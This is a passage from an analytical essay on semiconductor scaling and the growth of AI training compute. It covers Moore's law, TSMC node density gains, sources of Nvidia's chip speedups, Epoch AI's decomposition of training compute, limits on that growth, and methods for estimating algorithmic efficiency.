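| Apple A8 and A14 | 20 to 5 nm | 16 | 6.0 |

The designs in each pair are similar but not identical, so small differences between rows mean little. The four Intel pairs average a 1.75-fold gain per node, which corresponds to a shrink factor of 0.76. Each node between the late 1990s and 2012 therefore brought a similar gain, somewhat short of doubling. This period comes closer to a fixed improvement per step than any other since 1959.

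The transistor density of Apple's phone processors rose sixfold between the A8 of 2014 and the A14 of 2020, equivalent to doubling every 2.3 years. This was still fast progress, though far less than the names of the manufacturing processes imply.

### Changes of cadence

The time between nodes varied more than the table's column of threes and twos shows. William Holt, then head of Intel's technology and manufacturing group, wrote in a 2016 IEEE conference paper that the interval was commonly three years in the 1970s, then varied from one to five years until a concerted effort in the 1990s to reach a two-year cycle. Companies also moved to each new node at different times.

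Moore wrote in 2003 that manufacturers had halved linear dimensions about every six years since the early integrated circuits, usually in two steps that each scaled them by 0.7, so density doubled every three years. He had expected this pace to slow, but in the last few generations the interval between steps had shortened to two years. He found it amazing to see such a curve accelerate.

The shorter interval between steps raised the growth rate on a logarithmic scale by half, with no contribution from the step size. An account of Moore's law that includes only the 0.7 shrink leaves out the largest change in its pace between 1975 and the 2010s.

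The dates of nodes depend on what counts as production. ITRS earlier dated the 350, 250, 180 and 130 nm nodes to 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2001. In 2003 it made customer approval an explicit condition, and new data from DRAM makers moved the last three dates to 1998, 2000 and 2002. The first gap between nodes therefore grew from two years to three, while the other two stayed at two years. ITRS also requires monthly shipments of more than 10,000 units and a second company in production within three months, which helps explain why its date for 350 nm is later than the one in the table.

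ITRS expected the industry to return to three years per node and scheduled the 45, 32 and 22 nm nodes for 2010, 2013 and 2016. Makers of logic chips announced nodes with those names three or four years earlier, in about 2007, 2009 and 2012. But ITRS was forecasting the half-pitch of memory chips, and the logic makers' node names referred to something else, so the gap does not show that the industry beat the forecast.

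One company's record avoids some of these problems. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, dates its 40 nm process to 2008 and its 28 nm process to 2011. It began volume production at 7 nm in 2018, at 5 nm in 2020, at 3 nm in 2022 and at 2 nm in the last quarter of 2025. Its next full node, A14, is due in 2028. The gap between nodes was two years from 2018 to 2022 and has been about three years since.

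### The end of growth in chip area

Larger chips used to account for much of the growth in transistor count. Between the Intel 4004 of 1971 and the Pentium of 1993, area grew from 12 to 294 mm² and density rose 56-fold, so the transistor count rose about 1,400-fold. The increase in area accounted for 44% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Area contributed nothing over the next two decades, since a 2012 Core i7 had 450 times as many transistors as the Pentium on little more than half the area.

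Memory chips stopped getting larger at about the same time. Doering reports that by 2004, DRAM makers were taking four years to quadruple the number of bits per chip, with essentially no increase in chip size. He said size had also stopped increasing for most other chips, and called it the clearest case of saturation among the industry's trends. ITRS had already planned for this in 2003, with a target of less than 140 mm² for DRAMs in volume production. Chip makers were also finding fewer ways to save space in the memory cell. ITRS concluded that the number of bits per chip would double every two and a half years on average.

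Moore's law survived the change because transistor density began to grow faster just as chips stopped growing in area, which kept the growth rates of the two periods similar. If a new node doubles density every three years and chip area also doubles in that time, the number of transistors per chip doubles every eighteen months. If a new node doubles density every two years and area stays constant, the number doubles every two years.

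Semiconductor Digest argued in 2003 that manufacturers could already put more transistors on a chip than the market wanted, since there was no mass market for the largest memory chips that the old trend implied and processor designers could not yet use all the transistors available. It proposed redefining Moore's law as a trend in transistor size. Shrinking transistors would then account for all of Moore's law by definition, but the law would no longer cover the quantity that Moore set out to forecast.

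Manufacturers have since begun to increase silicon area again, now by combining several pieces in one package. Nvidia's Rubin, a 2026 AI processor, has 336 billion transistors on four pieces of silicon that work as one unit, and the two main pieces are as large as the manufacturing equipment allows. If such a package counts as one chip, its maker can raise the component count without making the components smaller.

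### Waves in Intel's densities

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, tested whether transistor density has grown at a steady rate. They collected data on Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013 and kept the densest product of each year. The number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months in the early years and every 25 months later, close to Moore's own figures. Density doubled more slowly, every 17 months at first and every 33 months later, because chip area also grew, doubling every 8.3 years on average over the whole period.

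Two exponentials fitted the densities poorly. The data stayed above or below the fitted lines for years at a time, and every point since 1999 was above them. Burg and Ausubel got a better fit with a sum of S-shaped curves, in which growth is fast at first and then levels off. Their best model has six of these curves. In a typical one, density rises about tenfold in six years and then hardly changes for at least three.

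The levels at which Burg and Ausubel's waves flatten out imply successive gains of about 19, 8, 11, 22 and 13 times. The midpoints of the waves fall in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008, 6 to 11 years apart. On this reading, the basic step in chip density is a package of technologies that raises density roughly tenfold. Burg and Ausubel tentatively link the waves to particular advances, such as the silicon gate around 1971 and lithography with deep-ultraviolet lasers in the 1990s.

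Individual chips show at least one of the flat periods in density. Intel's 80386, released in 1985, was no denser than its 80286 from 1982, because both used a 1.5 µm process. The 80486, released in 1989, was about two and a half times as dense as the 80386.

The case for exactly six waves is weaker. Burg and Ausubel searched for steep rises followed by flat spells of at least four years, so their procedure favored the pattern it found. They also followed only Intel's products, and a flat spell may mean only that Intel had not yet released a new design. In their statistical comparison, the waves did better than smooth exponentials even after a penalty for extra parameters, but they did not test a random walk with drift. Such a walk also stays on one side of a fitted line for years at a time, without any waves, and Farmer and Lafond found that it forecasts technology costs well. Burg and Ausubel's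 data are good evidence that density did not rise by an equal amount every two years, but much weaker evidence about the size and number of the real steps.

### The newest nodes

In its technical descriptions, TSMC compares each new process with an earlier one. It quotes *logic density*, which covers the circuits that compute, and *chip density*, which covers a mixture of circuits. The mixture is 50% logic, 30% SRAM (the memory cells used in processor caches) and 20% analog circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

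TSMC says its 7 nm process has three times the logic density of its 16 nm process, and it claimed another factor of 1.8 for 5 nm. It reports that N3E, the main version of its 3 nm process, has about 1.6 times the logic density of 5 nm. The 2 nm process, N2, adds a factor of only 1.2. A14 (14 ångströms, or 1.4 nm) should increase logic density by a factor of 1.23 and chip density by about 20%, according to TSMC. For memory cells, *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* (Schilling, 2026), a German-language report, gives gains of 6%, 11% and 28% for the last three nodes.

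| Step | Volume production of the new node | Logic | Memory cells | Mixed chip | Shrink factor that would give the logic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm to 5 nm | 2020 | 1.8 | – | – | 0.75 |
| 5 nm to N3E | 2022 (first 3 nm version) | 1.6 | 1.06 | – | 0.79 |
| N3E to N2 | late 2025 | 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| N2 to A14 | 2028 (planned) | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.2 | 0.90 |

TSMC's nodes no longer improve by a fixed step. The 5 nm node was close to a traditional one, with a gain in logic density equivalent to a shrink factor of 0.75. At N2, which took three years instead of two, the equivalent factor was 0.91. If every node brought 1.2 times the logic density and took three years, density would double in about 11 years. The name "A14" doesn't reflect this slowdown, since 1.4 divided by 2 is 0.7, the traditional shrink factor.

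Density gains slowed first in SRAM, the memory cells used in caches. Over the two nodes from 5 nm to N2, SRAM density rose by only 18%, against 92% for logic. Caches take up much of a modern processor, so this limits the density of the whole chip. SemiAnalysis' *Apple’s A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* found the effect in Apple's A14 phone processor, which is unrelated to TSMC's A14 node. TSMC had claimed a 1.8-fold gain in density for 5 nm, but Apple's chip achieved a 1.49-fold gain. It reached 78% of its theoretical density, whereas earlier Apple processors had reached more than 90%. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortfall to how little SRAM shrank.

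The arithmetic follows Amdahl's law, with area in place of time. According to TSMC, a typical phone processor is 60% logic, 30% SRAM and 10% analog and input-output circuits. If logic becomes 1.8 times as dense, it shrinks from 60 units of area to 33. Apple's overall density gain of 1.49 times means the total shrank from 100 units to 67, so the other circuits must have shrunk from 40 units to about 34. On these assumptions, they became only 1.18 times as dense.

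The 28% gain planned for memory cells at A14 would be a sharp recovery and would exceed the gain for logic. *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that TSMC planned trial production in 2027 and full production in 2028, so the figure remains a target.

Between full nodes, TSMC sells variants with smaller gains. A16, a variant for data-center chips, moves the power wiring to the back of the silicon, which frees space on the front for signal wiring. Tom's Hardware reports that A16's chip density is 1.07 to 1.10 times that of N2P, an improved version of N2 with the same design rules. TSMC had expected A16 to be ready in 2026 but now plans volume production for 2027, depending on its customers.

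Intel has also raised density by saving space inside a circuit. EEJournal reports that its Intel 4 process fits twice as many transistors into a square millimeter as Intel 7. Intel did this partly by building each transistor with fewer fins, the upright ridges of silicon that carry the current, and made up for the lost performance with better wiring. Both this change and the rewiring in A16 are examples of what Moore called cleverness in 1975. He expected that source of growth to run out within a few years. It may have done so for the simple memory layouts of his day, but new kinds of transistor gave designers new ways to save space.

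Holt similarly reported in the IEEE paper that the spacing of fins on Intel's 14 nm process had shrunk to 0.7 times its previous value, in line with the historical ratio. He added that three-dimensional transistors and changes in layout rules had helped density rise faster than the historical trend. The 0.7 ratio therefore still held for one physical dimension in 2014, although the density of the finished chip depended on much else.

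TSMC's newest plans make a fixed cadence harder to define. Tom's Hardware reports that the company will offer a new process for phones and personal devices every year and one for data centers every two years. One of the yearly processes, A13, is due in 2029 and reduces the linear dimensions of A14 by about 3% and the area by about 6%. Counting A13 as a node shortens the cadence to one year, while leaving it out gives steps of about 1.2 times in logic density, roughly three years apart. The growth rate hardly depends on this choice. Logic density is due to rise by a factor of 1.3 from N2 in late 2025 to A13 in 2029, which is a doubling time of about ten years.

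## Accounting for the growth of training compute

On TSMC's current plans, logic density will double about once a decade, while the training compute of frontier language models has been doubling every 5.2 months. Smaller transistors can therefore supply only a small part of that growth. Four factors determine how much compute a training run uses:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization × training time.

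*Utilization* is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's model database. Each chip can perform up to 312 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the training time at 90 to 100 days. Running at full speed for 95 days, the chips would have performed 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilization of about 33%.

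Since the factors multiply, their logarithms add. The next table compares GPT-4 with Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024. Meta reported a utilization of 38% to 43%. The training time of 68 days is calculated from the other numbers, assuming 40% utilization.

| Factor | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1-405B | Ratio | Natural log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 | 16,384 | 0.66 | −0.42 |
| Top speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 312 | 989 | 3.17 | +1.15 |
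| Utilization | 33% | 40% | 1.22 | +0.20 |
| Training time | 95 days | 68 days | 0.71 | −0.34 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | +0.59 |

Meta used 1.8 times as much compute as OpenAI, with fewer chips and in less time, because its Nvidia H100s were three times as fast. The pattern over the longer run is quite different.

### Epoch AI's decomposition

Epoch AI estimated how fast three of the factors have grown since 2018 in frontier models, meaning those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. It fitted an exponential trend to each factor and another to training compute.

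| Quantity | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Doubling time | Share of log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 2.0 years | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 1.3 years | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 1.6 years | 33% |
| Product of the three | 3.65 | – | 6.4 months | 100% |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17 | 3.74–4.62 | 5.8 months | – |

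The shares come from dividing each logarithm by the sum of all three. For chip speed, that is 0.344 divided by 1.294, or 27%. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The product, 3.65, is lower than the direct trend of 4.17, mainly because of missing data. Developers often publish one factor and not another, so each trend is estimated from a different set of models. When Epoch AI multiplied the factors only for models where it knew all three, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, which is not statistically significantly different from 4.17.

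The decomposition leaves out utilization, which might explain the gap, but the data are too imprecise to settle the effect of such a small factor. Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models, and these rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year. Multiplying 3.65 by 1.1 gives 4.01, which closes most of the gap, but multiplying 4.27 by 1.1 gives 4.70, which is too high.

Utilization can still matter for particular chips. According to Nvidia, better software alone made its A100 chips up to 2.5 times as fast in two and a half years on the industry's MLPerf training benchmarks. Such gains can't go on for long, because a developer who already achieves 40% utilization can increase compute by at most a factor of 2.5 by improving it.

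Independent data support the estimates for chips. Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, which is close to the 2.38-fold annual growth that the decomposition implies for the number of chips multiplied by their speed (1.41 × 1.69).

The estimate for training time is less certain. Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4 times a year for the five largest language models at any time since 2020, which would cut its share of the growth in compute from 33% to 28%. According to a separate accounting of electricity use in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, training runs became only four times longer in ten years. At 1.53 times a year, a fourfold increase would have taken a little over three years. The samples differ, but their differences don't obviously explain so large a discrepancy.

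The other shares depend somewhat on which models the analysis includes. If it includes the five largest models instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4 to 1.6 times a year.

### Why AI chips became faster

Chip speed in this decomposition doubles every two years, the same rate as transistor count in Moore's law. The match is misleading because much of the gain in speed came from changes unrelated to transistor size.

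In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down a thousandfold gain in the speed of the company's chips over ten years. In a later talk, transcribed as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he extended the account to a 5,000-fold gain over twelve years.

| Source of the gain | Ten years | Share of log gain | Twelve years | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
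| Number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | about 13 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Two pieces of silicon per chip | – | – | 2 | 8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 5,000 | 100% |

The value of 13 for complex instructions is what the other factors leave over from 5,000.

*Number formats* contributed most. Nvidia's 2012 chips used 32-bit numbers for neural-network arithmetic because Nvidia had designed them for graphics and scientific computing. Neural networks work with much less precise numbers, so Nvidia went from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4. To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts the work to about a quarter. Dally's factors are rough, since three halvings that each gained nearly a factor of four would give a total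 of almost 64, twice the 32 in the talk.

*Complex instructions* do more arithmetic for the same preparation energy. A chip spends about 30 picojoules fetching an instruction, decoding it and fetching the numbers it uses. A simple instruction then performs one multiplication and one addition, which take only 1.5 picojoules. In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two small matrices and adds the result to a third. It performs 128 operations, using 110 picojoules for the arithmetic and the same 30 for preparation. The total energy per operation falls from about 16 picojoules to 1.1, a factor of 14, which is close to the factor Dally attributes to complex instructions.

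*Sparsity* means that many of the numbers in a trained network are zero or can be set to zero. Since 2020, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip half of the multiplications in suitable networks.

The manufacturing process went from 28 nm to 4 nm, a ratio of 7, but Dally credits it with only a threefold gain in performance per watt. Dally adds that the spacing of metal lines, the length that matters most for density, shrank by slightly less than a factor of 3. Node names also overstate the shrinkage in the chip record.

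The speeds of successive chips, in trillions of operations per second, show how uneven the steps were.

| Chip | Year | Process | Speed | Ratio to previous | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 28 nm | 3.94 | – | – |
| M40 | 2015 | 28 nm | 6.84 | 1.7 | – |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 21.2 | 3.1 | New process, 16-bit numbers |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 nm | 125 | 5.9 | Matrix instruction |
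| Q8000 | 2018 | 16 nm | 261 | 2.1 | Matrix instruction for 8-bit numbers |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 1,248 | 4.8 | New process, sparsity |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm | 4,000 | 3.2 | New process, 8-bit floating-point numbers |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 4 nm | about 20,000 | about 5 | 4-bit numbers, two pieces of silicon |

The largest step, from P100 to V100, involved no new node, and neither did the steps to the M40 and the Q8000. Together these three steps account for 36% of the logarithmic gain since 2012. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt reports Dally's view that engineers a generation ago could rely on the physics of ever smaller and faster chips, while each new processor now needs new inventions. This differs from repeating a 0.7 shrink, although it produced a fairly straight line on a logarithmic scale.

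Dally's numbers are top speeds for running trained models, at the lowest precision each chip supports. Training has usually needed 16-bit numbers and can't skip half the multiplications so easily. Top speed for training therefore rose from 3.94 trillion FLOP/s on the K20X to 989 trillion on the H100, about 250-fold rather than 1,000-fold. From the V100 to the H100, it rose only 7.9-fold in five years, or 1.5-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.41.

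Dally's breakdown of the growth in total training compute has the same problem. Dally estimates that training a leading model took 10 million times as much compute in about 2024 as in 2012, and attributes a factor of 5,000 to faster chips and a factor of 2,000 to using more of them. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips would account for 53% of the growth, twice the share Epoch AI estimates. But training AlexNet took two chips, and training GPT-4 took an estimated 25,000. The number of chips therefore rose by a factor of about 12,500, which leaves much less of the growth to attribute to speed and makes Epoch AI's breakdown the better guide to training.

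### The contribution of smaller transistors

There are two simple ways to combine these accounts. If the manufacturing process supplied 13% of the gain in chip speed, and chip speed supplied 27% of the growth in training compute, then smaller transistors supplied 3.5% of the total. Alternatively, a 2.5-fold process gain over ten years is 1.096-fold a year, and the logarithm of that is 7% of the logarithm of the combined annual growth in Epoch AI's three factors. The first estimate is lower because it uses Dally's chips, which doubled in speed every year, so the same process gain was a smaller share of their total gain.

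Both calculations probably understate the role of transistors since 2018. The switch to 16-bit numbers and matrix instructions came before then, and a training run could benefit from each only once. Comparing two later chips in the same 16-bit format avoids this problem. The H100 is 3.17 times as fast as the A100 and, according to Epoch AI's chip sales data, uses 700 watts instead of 400, so it does 1.81 times as much work per watt. If the newer manufacturing process accounts for all of that gain in efficiency, transistors contributed 51% of the gain in speed, or about 14% of the growth in training compute. Better circuit design must also have improved efficiency, so 14% is a high estimate.

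A reasonable range is therefore 4% to 14%, and I would not expect a better estimate without a more detailed breakdown of recent chips.

 Even if transistors had supplied all of the gain in chip speed, their share could not exceed 27%.

This decomposition accounts for the growth but does not fully explain its causes. Smaller transistors also reduce the cost and energy of each operation, so a developer with a fixed budget can afford more chips. The decomposition counts those extra chips as growth in quantity.

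Performance per dollar has also improved unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown at an annual rate of 49% since 2023. It hardly rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

Higher spending explains more of the growth in training compute than better chips do. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grew 3.5 times a year, while training compute grew 5 times a year. Compute per dollar therefore grew by a factor of about 1.43 a year, and higher spending accounted for 78% of the logarithmic growth in compute. *Data on AI Models* has an older estimate of 2.4 times a year for costs. Combined with the trend of 4.17 times a year in training compute, that estimate gives spending a share of 61%.

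### Record training runs

If training compute grew by a fixed improvement per step, each record-setting run would exceed the last by a similar factor after a similar interval. The table lists the main records since 2017 for which Epoch AI has published estimates.

| Model | Developer | Release | FLOP | Ratio to row above | Time since row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Master and Zero | DeepMind | 2017 | over 10²³ | over 10 | – |
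| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | under 3 | about 3 years |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 70 | 34 months |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 | 9 months |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.3 | 14 months |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 | 5 months |

The 70-fold rise in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came in more than one step, since Epoch AI names two other record-breaking models from those years, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM. Three equal steps would have been 11 months apart, each raising compute about fourfold. The other ratios range from 1.1 to more than 10, so the steps were far from equal.

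The two AlphaGo programs, which play the board game Go, are the most extreme case. According to Epoch AI, they used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model, and no developer published another run of similar size until 2020. Most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which is one reason Epoch AI treats them as outliers.

Grok-3 took about 9 times as much compute to train as Gemini Ultra. Google DeepMind trained Gemini Ultra on an estimated 57,000 chips and xAI trained Grok-3 on 100,000, or 1.75 times as many. By the identity, the remaining factor of 5.3 must have come from faster chips, longer training or better utilization.

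The estimates behind these ratios are rough. Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-4 runs from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It labels its figure for Gemini Ultra "speculative", by which it means that the true value may be up to 30 times larger or smaller, so Gemini Ultra may not have set a record. The figure for Grok-3 should be accurate to within a factor of 3, so the jump to Grok-3 is probably real, but its size is uncertain. For some other models, Epoch AI had to infer compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute is known.

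Despite the uneven steps, a constant growth rate predicts the records fairly well. Epoch AI calculated that growth of 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-3 would give 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ by that of Gemini Ultra. The estimated training compute of both models falls within those ranges. The same calculation gives 2 to 6 × 10²⁶ for the release date of Grok-3, which also fits that model's estimated compute.

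It fits less well after that. In a 2026 summary, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The trend implies a run of 3 × 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2026, or 6 to 20 times the compute of Grok 4. Developers have released little information about leading closed models since early 2025, so they may have done such a run without disclosing its size. They may also have found better uses for their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large companies use a great deal of compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long run.

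Data centers are better documented, because outsiders can follow their construction through satellite images and permits. Epoch AI lists each new record for computing capacity at a single site, measured in *H100 equivalents*, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Date | Site | H100 equivalents | Ratio to previous | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | – | – |
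| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 1.25 | 22 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 2.0 | 168 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 1.5 | 126 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 1.23 | 113 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 1.27 | 70 |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 | 1.04 | 66 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 1.41 | 24 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 1.10 | 66 |

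Epoch AI summarizes the series as a doubling every seven months. The steps range from 4% to 100%, and the intervals between them from 22 to 168 days. The largest step accounts for 31% of the logarithmic growth. In the random-step model, this much variation in step size raises the variance to about 1.5 times what random timing alone would produce.

The trend looks smooth partly because several companies were building at once, so when one project slowed, another took the record. By November 2026 the largest site, Colossus 2, had reached an estimated 1.5 million H100 equivalents, about twice the May record and in line with the trend.

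### How the measured growth rate has changed

The best-known early estimate is from *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is about 11.5-fold growth a year. Later estimates are much lower. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) estimated about 4-fold growth a year for notable models, a broader group that includes highly cited and widely used models.

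| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs (Amodei and Hernandez) | 2012 to 2018 | 11.5 | 3.4 months |
| Notable models | 2010 to 2022 | 4 | 6 months |
| Ten largest models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest models, without AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 | 5.8 months |
| Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months |

Each row covers a different group of models, so the rows don't form a single series. The early estimate depended heavily on its end point, AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI found that the two AlphaGo programs alone could distort the trend for frontier models. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and lowers the later growth rate from 4.2x to 3.3x a year.

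Even without them, Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth at the frontier slowed between late 2016 and 2019. Epoch AI suggests that early experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. The explanation fits the identity well, though Epoch AI is not confident in it, because the number of chips in a run can rise very quickly while most of the available chips are used for other work.

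Language models went through a similar change. Their training compute grew by an average of about 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024. For the ten largest, growth slowed to about 5-fold a year around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest models of other kinds. The 90% range for this later rate is 3.1 to 7.3, which includes the present figure of 5, so the rate may not have changed since then.

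Growth in the supply of chips has slowed more clearly. Nvidia's sales surged after the release of ChatGPT, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, this quarterly total has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

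### What limits each factor

Training compute has grown 5-fold a year, while the supply of chips has grown 2.5-fold. Developers have made up the difference by training for longer and by using a larger share of the world's chips. Both have limits, so training compute cannot outgrow the chip supply forever.

The limit on training time comes from the cost of starting early. Suppose a developer wants to finish a model by a certain date. A run of length *L* must begin *L* years before that date, with the chips and methods available then. If the two together improve at a continuous rate *g*, an early start reduces their quality by a factor of exp(−*gL*), so the effective compute of the finished model is proportional to

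*L* × exp(−*gL*).

This is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35-fold. Then *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. In a longer run, the developer would lose more from using outdated chips and methods than it would gain from the extra time.

The result depends mostly on the pace of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. If algorithms improve 2-fold a year, the best length for a training run is 12 months. If they improve 6-fold, it is under 6 months. Epoch AI's range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. At the current rate of growth, training runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

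When that happens, a factor that has supplied about a third of the growth will stop contributing. In the decomposition, annual growth would fall from 3.65 times to 2.38 times. To make up for this, developers would have to multiply the number of chips per run by 2.59 each year instead of 1.69.

Frontier labs still have room to expand their computing power faster than the world's stock grows for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute used less than half. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

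If two companies start with 20% of the stock of chips and their holdings grow 4-fold a year while the total stock grows 3-fold, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in about five. If growth in the total stock slows to 2.5-fold, they reach 80% in about three years. These shares include the chips that serve customers and run experiments, so a single training run uses a much smaller share. Developers could also enlarge their biggest runs by moving chips from other work, but they would give up revenue or research.

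Once the leading developers can barely increase their share of total compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the total. If training runs also can't get any longer and total compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, training compute would double every nine months instead of every five.

Spending limits how fast total compute can grow. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year. To keep training compute growing fourfold a year without giving training a larger share of total compute, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even with better chips. Even doubling for three years from $1 trillion would bring annual spending to $8 trillion. Financing is already becoming tighter. Epoch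 AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment by five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

Growth in chip speed is also limited, because Nvidia has nearly used up some of the sources of improvement that Dally describes. Preparing instructions once took 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic and now takes about 11% as much, so eliminating it would save only a tenth of the energy. Number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 4, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Dally sees further gains from new ways to represent numbers and from skipping more zeros, but these would be new improvements rather than repetitions of the old ones.

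If spending stopped growing, developers could still add chips to their existing stock for years. But the capacity they bought each year would grow only as fast as performance per dollar. At the recent average of 49% a year, it would double every 1.7 years.

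## Estimating algorithmic efficiency from past models

Researchers can estimate training compute from the number of chips, their speed, their utilization and the training time, but algorithmic efficiency has no such parts to estimate separately. Most estimates of its growth come from comparing existing models by release date, training compute and performance. There are two ways to turn that comparison into a growth rate.

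One way to estimate algorithmic efficiency from past models is to fix a level of performance and track the least compute that anyone has needed to reach it. If that record falls from 10²² to 10²¹ FLOP in two years, the requirement has fallen 3.2-fold a year. Another way is to fit a formula linking performance, compute and date to a whole set of models. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, calls these approaches "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics". The first assumes little but uses only the few models that set records. The second uses many more models, but can give the wrong rate if the formula is wrong.

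### Early estimates for image recognition

Hernandez and Brown's estimate of a 44-fold gain at AlexNet's level of accuracy depends on how long AlexNet's developers trained it. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold if the developers had stopped after 62 passes through the training images. The extra training has little effect on the long-run rate, since excluding it lengthens the doubling time over seven years by less than two months. But it has a large effect on the first step in the record, from AlexNet to the next network, which shrinks from 4.3-fold to about 2.9-fold without it.

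In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a formula to data on image classifiers and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy had halved every nine months. The 95% interval, 4 to 25 months, includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months. Epoch AI's summary of their work, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, attributes about 45% of the progress in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. Over three quarters of the algorithmic part came from using compute more effectively, and the rest from using data more effectively.

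### A formula fitted to 231 language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extended this approach to language models in 2024. They collected over 400 models and kept the 231 for which they knew the size, the amount of training text, the publication date and the performance on one of three standard collections of text. They measured performance by *loss*. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the loss is the average of −ln(probability) for those that actually come next. A loss of 3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, since e³ is about 20.

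Ho and colleagues started from a formula that other researchers had published in 2022:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

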